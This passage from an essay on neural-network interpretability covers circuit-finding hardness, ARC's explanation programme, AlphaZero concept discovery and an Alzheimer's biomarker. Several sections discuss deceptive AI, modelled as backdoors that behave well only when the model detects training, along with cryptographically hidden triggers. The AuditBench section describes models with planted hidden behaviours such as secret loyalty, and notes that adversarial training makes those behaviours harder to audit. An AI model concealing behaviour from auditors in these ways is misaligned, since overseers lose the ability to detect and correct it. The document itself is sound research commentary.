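Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, later gave the plan almost no chance of succeeding in full. Matolcsi's main worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and the reasons for that are in history, not in the weights. Any explanation of the network therefore has to start from some unexplained facts. But if those facts can include "the model behaves well whenever we test it", the explanation covers nothing that matters for safety.

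The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might rediscover the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and run out of time before it gets to the model's own reasoning. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search to the right facts.

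Matolcsi also doubted the no-coincidence principle itself. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, n, there is an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had looked for a simple reason and found none.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts facts without explanation only when they describe data from the outside world. It also no longer has to decide which details deserve an explanation, because a single explanation covers the structure of the whole network and the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on them. Christiano would prefer to accept the simplest facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model, whereas "this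 model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

This reply makes the goal clearer and easier to test. It answers the worry about good behaviour in principle, since a rule that favours simple facts would not allow good behaviour to be treated as a brute fact. It also makes the task more ambitious, as Christiano accepts, because ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward computation as a brute fact. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks by its own standard.

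### Does training produce only readable networks?

A more optimistic argument does not depend on ARC's programme. Training is efficient, so any function it learns from examples must be learnable in a reasonable time. It could not reliably learn the secret-bearing functions of Daniely and colleagues from examples, because doing so would break the pseudorandom generator. Gradient descent also works by small improvements, so it could not gradually build a scrambled program that is useless until every part is in place. On this view, trained networks should contain only structure that was simple enough to build up step by step.

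In the closest supporting result, Christiano and colleagues proved that defenders can efficiently recognise triggers in any efficiently learnable class of functions. But the theorem applies only if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, whatever the distribution of inputs. One successful training run on one dataset doesn't show that such an algorithm exists for all networks of that size, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general polynomial-size circuits.

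It is also hard to say exactly what gradient descent can't learn. Several known limits apply to algorithms that use only averages over the data. Daniely and colleagues note that these include some versions of gradient descent, but not the common one that uses training examples individually.

The larger problem is that the argument is about the function a network computes, but a reader has to interpret its weights. Many different networks compute the same function, and some are much harder to read than others. If an auditor trains a new network to imitate the old one, the result may be no easier to understand. Training also leaves in place some structure that it did not create. For example, the honest networks of Bogdanov and colleagues learn ordinary tasks well on top of a random first layer, but collisions in that layer remain infeasible to find.

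Christiano and colleagues consider informal obfuscation in trained networks much more plausible than the cryptographic kind, but they do not define or measure it. It could mean, for example, that a simple rule is spread over many neurons that also serve other functions. Gradient descent does not select against this, because it optimizes for accurate outputs and not for readability. They point to the continuing effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, but slow progress could equally mean that the tools are immature.

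The two views are therefore compatible, since training may be limited to learnable functions and still store them in a form that is very hard to read. Informal obfuscation has not been proven to resist every efficient method, so better tools might overcome it, though they could not overcome true cryptographic obfuscation.

Christiano and colleagues have another reason not to rely on learnability. They are interested in backdoors as a model of deceptive AI, a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being trained. If ordinary learning produced the deception, a defence that learns a replacement model in a similar way might reproduce it. Defences that examine the mechanism instead may avoid this.

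## Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

Adolfi and colleagues start from the worst case because researchers know little about the structure of real circuit-finding problems. They also suggest that worst-case results give a lower bound on how hard the real problems are. No theorem implies this, so the claim depends entirely on experiments. In those experiments, automated methods often disagree about which circuit produces a behaviour. Some of the circuits do not reproduce the network's outputs, and others include surplus parts or vary with the task and the settings. Adolfi and colleagues say this is because methods fast enough to use are good only at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may include many superfluous components.

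Nobody trains a language model to encode clique problems, and training might produce regularities that make good circuits easy to find. Simple searches would then work well even though the general problem is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it.

That evidence is hard to interpret because a search can give poor results for reasons other than computational hardness. If hardness is the cause, a better circuit exists and more computation would find it. If the network contains several equally good circuits, more computation would find more of them but would not settle which one to report. If the researcher has divided the network into the wrong units, every faithful circuit is large, but a different division would give a small one.

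### Three ways to search GPT-2

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compares three search methods on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It treats the model as a graph of 158 components, mostly attention heads and perceptron layers, joined by about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges. It has a faithfulness score of 1 if it gives the same next-word probabilities as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the model with every edge cut.

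The first method was ACDC, which greedily prunes one edge at a time. The second was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The third was a policy, a small neural network that Khadka trained to choose which edges to remove. For five of the behaviours, the table gives the number of edges each method needed for a score of at least 0.9.

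| Behaviour | ACDC | Model runs for ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "from 1812 to 18" with a later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Completing an acronym | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Naming a country's capital | not reached (best 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 | 650 (score 0.89) |

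The first two behaviours look nothing like the worst case. About 0.3% of the edges are enough, and the faster gradient method finds circuits about as small as the slower method does. On the syllogism task, EAP-IG fails to find a faithful circuit even with 3,000 edges, although ACDC finds one with 108. EAP-IG therefore fails because its search misses a small circuit that exists. But finding that circuit took only a few thousand runs of the model, not an exponential number.

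ACDC prunes greedily, so it can stop at a circuit much larger than the smallest one. We don't know how much larger its circuits are, and finding out would require a lower bound on circuit size, like the one Hadad and colleagues computed for a digit network of about 30 neurons.

ACDC's failure on capitals is also less serious than it appears. The graph does contain a faithful circuit, since EAP-IG reached 0.92 using edges from it. Khadka concludes that ACDC cannot capture the behaviour faithfully within this graph, but tried it at only three settings, and a more cautious one would have kept more edges.

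Induction, the continuation of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, is harder to interpret. Khadka left it out because a faithful circuit was possible only when the candidates included about 16,000 edges, half the graph. This result is consistent with two explanations. The behaviour may involve thousands of edges, in which case edges between whole components are poor units for describing it, or EAP-IG, which chose the candidates, may have ranked a few essential edges very low.

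### A search procedure that transfers

The way the learned policy was made is more interesting than the size of its circuits. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours, four variants of each of three tasks. At each step, the policy takes as input the remaining edges and the circuit's faithfulness, then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts every edge out of one component, or stops. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if the score drops below a target.

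Khadka then applied the policy to seven behaviours that were not used in its training. Without further training, it scored 0.997 on choosing between "he" and "she" but only 0.83 on the simple syllogism. After eighty rounds of extra training on each new behaviour, all seven scores were at least 0.89. Policies trained from scratch found circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, even after 200 rounds. Both groups chose from the same 3,000 candidate edges, so the candidates cannot explain the difference. The behaviours must have something in common that makes the search easier once a policy has learned it.

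This is direct evidence of helpful structure, though only in one network. It also saved no effort overall. Training took about 600,000 runs of the model and the extra rounds about 40,000 per behaviour, more than ACDC needed to find smaller circuits in most cases.

### Networks with a known circuit

A faithful circuit need not be the mechanism the network uses, so Khadka compared the policy's circuits with ones people had worked out by hand. For the six new behaviours with named components, the policy's circuits included 42 of the 44. This is a weak test, because several hundred edges can touch most of the 158 components. Two further checks are more convincing. Removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not work.

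Hand-found circuits may themselves be wrong, so when a method fails to recover one, the error may be in the circuit rather than the method. *InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem with 85 small transformers whose circuits are known by construction, plus one that follows a simplified version of a circuit from GPT-2. To make one of the 85, researchers write a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer and compile it into weights. They then train a second transformer to do the same computation in the same components, but with weights more like those of an ordinary network.

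These networks are useful for testing whether a method is accurate, but they show little about how the difficulty grows with network size. The transformer based on the GPT-2 circuit has six layers, each with four attention heads and one multilayer perceptron. That makes 30 components and about a billion subsets, few enough for a computer to try them all. The known circuit also may not be the smallest sufficient one, so a method could recover it every time without solving the problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard.

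There is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes ordinary pretrained models, scores methods on how faithful their circuits are over a range of sizes, so two methods could both score well with different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition using this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

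### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. It tests how well researchers can understand networks when size is hardly an obstacle. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

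The smallest network that ARC analysed reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has two hidden neurons and ten weights. With ideal weights, one neuron would end up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. The active neuron shows which number is smaller. The trained weights come close to this. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear and checked each region. From the weights alone, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

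ARC also measures how complete an explanation is by counting, in bits, the surprising facts it relies on. For example, checking whether a weight is positive adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11. An explanation is complete if its total, plus any surprise left over, is no more than the amount of selection needed to find the weights in training. The total here was about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for a network in which two pairs of numbers had to be almost exactly equal.

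The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling and "more-or-less" understand the network. The one after that has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into it but hasn't fully explained it.

ARC found part of the mechanism. Five of the 16 neurons track the largest number so far while leaving some numbers out. This is useful because leaving out one number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the handmade one.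 ARC also could not calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

The computation needed to find a small circuit can't be the reason, because 16 neurons have only 65,536 subsets and a laptop could test every one on a large set of examples. If all 16 matter, the smallest circuit is the whole network, and knowing that explains very little. Single neurons may be the wrong units, or the network may compute its answer in a way that has no short description. ARC's analysis does not show which explanation is right.

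The region-by-region method that worked for ten weights does become impractical for longer computations, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. ARC expects that a full explanation would have to combine this method with the search for meaningful features, and that algorithms would have to do most of the work.

### Circuits that change with the examples

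Circuit searches start from a set of examples, and small changes to the set can change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts, even though the behaviour was the same.

Anani and colleagues' remedy is to run the search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and keep the components that almost always appear. Suppose each run discards every example with 90% probability, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone changes five examples, about 59% of runs will discard all five and give the same result. The change can affect at most about 41% of runs, so the component would still appear in more than half. The method therefore guarantees that changing any five examples would not reverse the majority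 decision about that component.

Anani and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. In the image classifiers, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual images and had up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, the stable circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with no loss of accuracy. In a circuit for recognising crocodiles, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

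Much of the instability in these tests seems to have come from surplus components that happened to suit a particular set of examples. Repeated sampling removed them without any exponential search, and what was left worked better. If the instability had come from two interchangeable circuits alternating between runs, each component would have appeared in only some of the runs, and the method would have discarded both circuits and left something that did not work.

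A circuit can also change because the network itself does something different. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divides addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, it ranks more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters, by how much removing each edge hurts performance. No two rankings were identical, which is unsurprising with so many edges, but the subtasks fell into about five families. Problems whose first number was longer were in a different family from problems whose second number was longer. Order should not matter in addition, but reversing the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. Even a perfect search might well have returned different circuits here, because the model seems to lack a single method for addition.

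Results also vary with the choice of test. Researchers can replace the components outside a circuit with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. It also cites earlier work showing that two circuits can share many components without both being faithful, so researchers have to test directly whether a new circuit is as good as an old one.

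### Several correct circuits

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports a further result from Méloux and colleagues. One algorithm can match several circuits in a network, and one circuit can match several algorithms, so the usual tests do not single out one explanation.

A small example shows why better search does not help. It is another network that combines its components by XOR, this time with four inputs and six components.

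| Pair | One component | The other component | The pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₂ |
| B | x₃ | x₃ XOR x₂ | x₂ |
| C | x₄ | x₄ XOR x₂ | x₂ |

Each pair gives x₂, and three copies of x₂ combine to x₂, so the network outputs x₂. No single component outputs x₂, so the smallest circuits have two components. There are three such circuits, and they share no components. Each is faithful on every input. A researcher who found pair A would say that the network works through x₁, while another who found pair B would say that it works through x₃.

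The question "which circuit produces this behaviour?" has more than one right answer here, and neither kind of hardness accounts for that. Even if P = NP, a fast algorithm would list all three circuits without giving a reason to choose one. There is also no key that would identify a single correct circuit, because no one has hidden anything. The researcher has to ask a more specific question or accept all the answers. The ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants to know what the network computes, because all three circuits give the rule "output x₂". But it matters a great deal when trying to disable the behaviour, since removing pair A changes the output but removing A and B together restores it.

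Redundancy might make it easier to find a circuit in a trained network, but it also makes two searches less likely to return the same one.

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a network's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than that of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

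Sun and Toneva first tried it on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. So although all 600 networks did the same task with at least 96% accuracy, their internal activity reflected which algorithm they used.

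When ordinary language models had to name who receives something, the test gave average scores of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could affect internal activity even if the algorithms were the same.

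### Better units and easier networks

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. Many had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts and began to study learned combinations of neurons instead. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

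These findings are evidence against the view that trained networks are too tangled to interpret, but they don't show that small circuits are easy to find. The set of strong activations differs from one input to the next, so a circuit that has to work on many inputs may need most of the neurons. Distinguishing an activating passage from random text is also a fairly easy test.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that networks look tangled largely because of old designs. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With ordinary changes to the design, but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, some of the failures that Adolfi and colleagues attribute to hard search problems may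 be due more to particular designs.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a transformer with most of its weights forced to stay at zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. They then pruned it and a dense transformer that predicted text about equally well on a set of simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing these components from the full model severely damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in dense models.

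Pruning found circuits 16 times smaller in the sparse network than in the dense one, although the two networks were about equally good at predicting text. One explanation is that a dense network spreads a simple behaviour over many neurons and weights, which makes them poor units for describing it. Pruning may also work less well on dense networks and miss small circuits that exist. Nobody knows the size of the smallest circuit in the dense network, so the difference could reflect either cause or both.

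Sparse weights do not remove the worst case, because the networks in Adolfi and colleagues' proof are already very sparse. In the network built from 1,000 people with 100,000 friendships, only about 0.3% of the possible weights between neighbouring layers are nonzero, and finding the smallest circuit is still as hard as finding the clique. If small circuits are easy to find in trained sparse networks, part of the reason must be something that training produced, and no theorem yet describes it.

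## Does useful knowledge depend on solving the hard problems?

For most purposes, useful knowledge does not depend on solving the hard problems. Researchers have taught chess champions ideas found inside one network, and have found a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood by examining another. Neither result involved searching for a smallest circuit or proving anything about every possible input.

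Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proofs apply to anyone who needs a small faithful circuit, but many people who want to learn from a network need something else.

### Four requests and the problems behind them

Some researchers want to know how a network computes its outputs, so the circuit itself is the result they want. Others study the network to learn about something else, such as proteins or chess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism found in a network as only a hypothesis about such a subject, because the network may make its predictions by a different process from the one that produced the data. Researchers need new experiments or measurements to determine whether the hypothesis is true.

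The table matches four things that a user might want to the problem that each one poses.

| What the user wants | Problem to solve | Difficulty | What would confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new concept | Find a pattern of activity that separates two sets of examples | Polynomial time, if the pattern is linear | Learners do better on new examples |
| A predictive feature | Find a measurement that the network relies on and that predicts the outcome by itself | Polynomial time, if researchers test candidates one by one | New data from outside the network |
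| A hidden rule | Find an input that sets off the behaviour | NP-hard in general, and infeasible if cryptography hides the triggers | One run of the network |
| A guarantee that nothing else is present | Prove that a stated rule gives the network's output on every input | coNP-complete | No short proof in general |

Of the four requests, only the guarantee is a claim about all inputs. It still requires less than finding the smallest circuit that is faithful on every input, which is Σ2p-complete, because the user already has a rule and only wants it checked. None of the four requests requires a minimum circuit. Extra components make a circuit harder to read, but they do not make what users learn from it about the subject false.

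A user who can accept some risk can replace the guarantee with sampling. If the network follows the rule on all of 30,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that it breaks the rule on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network. But the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, so it offers no protection against an attacker who knows a rare trigger.

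### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

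Schut and colleagues compare this search to finding a needle in a haystack, because a network has so many possible internal representations. They made it manageable by defining a concept in advance as a list of weights on the neurons of one layer. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for weights that, at each step, scored its preferred continuation higher than several it had rejected.

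Suppose a layer has three neurons and each continuation has two steps. Compared with the rejected continuation, the preferred one raises the first neuron by 2 at both steps. It raises the second neuron by 1 and then lowers it by 1, and it raises the third by 1 at the second step only. If we require the score to be at least 1 higher at each step, the weights (½, 0, 0) achieve this with the smallest total. The concept then depends on the first neuron alone. (The published condition asks only that the score be no lower, which weights of zero would satisfy, so a working version needs some margin.)

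Finding the weights with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard in general. Schut and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which takes only polynomial time and tends to make most of the weights zero, but does not guarantee the fewest nonzero entries. Their method also misses any concept that AlphaZero does not store linearly.

To choose the layers, they compared AlphaZero's activity on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for its own games and 7,857 for the human games, so its own games could involve something new. Results from another chess network give a further reason to look at later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from that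 network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that their method missed.

Schut and colleagues rejected more than 98% of the candidate concepts in two steps. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because directions from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than directions from human games.

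Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each studied three or four, and attempted about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. In the lesson, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the first set, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. One went from none of 12 to five, while the player with the best initial score went from six of 16 to seven of 15.

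In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking a pawn move, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, whereas without it the sacrifice would lose.

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

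It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts themselves. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. The earlier version of AlphaZero was trained on such positions, and it improved much less than it did on the concept positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have just encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who already look for them.

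The players learned the concepts from examples, and nobody has put the concepts fully into words. Schut and colleagues describe them but warn that the descriptions may miss much of their depth. The concepts are less readable than the knowledge Olah hoped to extract from a translation network, but people could use them, and the researchers obtained them without finding a circuit.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

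The best-documented recent scientific case is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

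Goodfire first trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a fragment from the network's last layer. The layer contained accurate information about the fragment's length and chemical marks, but less about where in the genome it came from. The network might not use all of this information, so Goodfire then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the layer's activity into features, and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

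This was unexpected because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's disease to the chemical marks, not to fragment length, although cancer researchers were already using fragment patterns for early detection. Goodfire therefore built a much simpler model that used only length. Goodfire calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. It then tested the model on 25 people from a separate study.

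| Information used | Score on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5. Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap so much that data from 25 people are not enough to show that it is better than the chemical marks. The combined model scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, which suggests that it does not simply detect any degenerative brain disease.

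This result still needs a larger trial, so Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page is premature in calling it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). Goodfire notes that fragment length could reflect some other difference between the groups, and that only laboratory work can establish a biological cause.

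The simple model does not have to be faithful to Pleiades. Goodfire tested it against diagnoses, so the test would have been just as valid if the company had misread the network. Even a perfect circuit for Pleiades would not show whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the samples were collected. Researchers used the network to choose which of many possible measurements to try first, and they needed only a partial understanding of it to do that.

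Researchers have also extracted a procedure rather than a hypothesis. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) concerns scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, whose internal activity contains a geometric structure that corresponds to the development of blood cells. The paper describes how to turn this structure into a reusable algorithm and then compress it into an interpretable form. It describes the result as the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model by mechanistic interpretability.

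### When the network has not learned the mechanism

A network can predict well without containing the knowledge a scientist wants. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) review attempts to learn science from trained models and find mixed results. In protein models, researchers have recovered features that match known binding sites and structural patterns. In scGPT and a similar model, attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. In the starkest case, models predicted the paths of planets accurately but, according to probes, had not learned Newton's laws.

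Posner and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is often the model's limited knowledge rather than the difficulty of interpreting the model. The planetary evidence is open to question because a probe can miss knowledge stored in a form it does not fit. The evidence on genes is harder to dismiss because some of it comes from the models' predictions. When researchers asked the foundation models to predict the effects of altering a gene's activity, they did no better than simpler methods. A model that understood which genes control which should have done better.

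If this is right, better search would not help in these cases. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding smallest circuits would find the smallest circuit in the model that predicts orbits, but that circuit would not contain Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues propose changing the training instead, so that models organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms from the start.

### Looking for planted behaviour

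Auditors who look for a hidden rule have an advantage over scientists, because in an auditing experiment somebody knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours. Some models defer too readily to the user, some oppose AI regulation, and others are secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI agent then investigates each model with whichever tools the researchers give it.

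The most effective tools used other models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. An auditor can search over inputs this way without seeing any weights, and a single conversation can be enough to reveal the behaviour. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that auditors need small circuits to find this kind of rule. Barez and colleagues also say in their survey that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

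Audit success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Auditors had more success with models trained on invented documents than with models trained on demonstrations, and stronger adversarial training made the audits harder still. A developer can therefore use ordinary training to make a behaviour harder to find, without using cryptography.

This kind of concealment is learned. It has no secret key, and there is no proof that it resists every efficient test. Some tools were clearly better than others in these audits, but changing the auditor's tools would make no noticeable difference if the behaviours were cryptographically undetectable. Planted behaviours such as flattery can also show up in many ordinary conversations, whereas the triggers for the cryptographic backdoors in the theorems almost never occur by chance.

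Success on these models does not imply that an auditor could certify a model as clean. All 56 contain a planted behaviour, and finding one is easier than showing that a model has none. An auditor who finds nothing in an unfamiliar model may have missed something, and ruling that out for every input would require solving the hard problem.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks completely, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors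 based on such translations, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

The Jacobian lens, one of the team's tools, shows why a partial reading can take so much less computation. It measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect what the model computes later, averages these effects over many positions in a text, and uses the average to convert the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The improved version still uses one linear map per layer, so reading a layer takes a single matrix multiplication.

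Such a translation into words covers one input at a time and can leave out some of what the model is doing, so it doesn't require finding a smallest circuit or making a claim about all inputs. But it isn't guaranteed to be correct. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, flexible maps found an algorithm in untrained networks, which is a reason to be more suspicious of a translation when the translator is powerful.

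The announcement is weak evidence that computational hardness stopped the team, since a poor choice of units could also explain the difficulty. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to how hard the original goal was. Recent models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs reveals less. Several have also behaved badly enough that Anthropic needed to find out why.

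Researchers disagree about the prospects for reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding most neurons individually would still not explain how they work together, and the hardness proofs apply to that problem.

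The announcement has even less bearing on cryptographic hiding. Anthropic was studying models it had trained itself, and its difficulties arose without anyone planting a backdoor. Its success in translating activity into text does not show that the same tools could find a cryptographically hidden backdoor.
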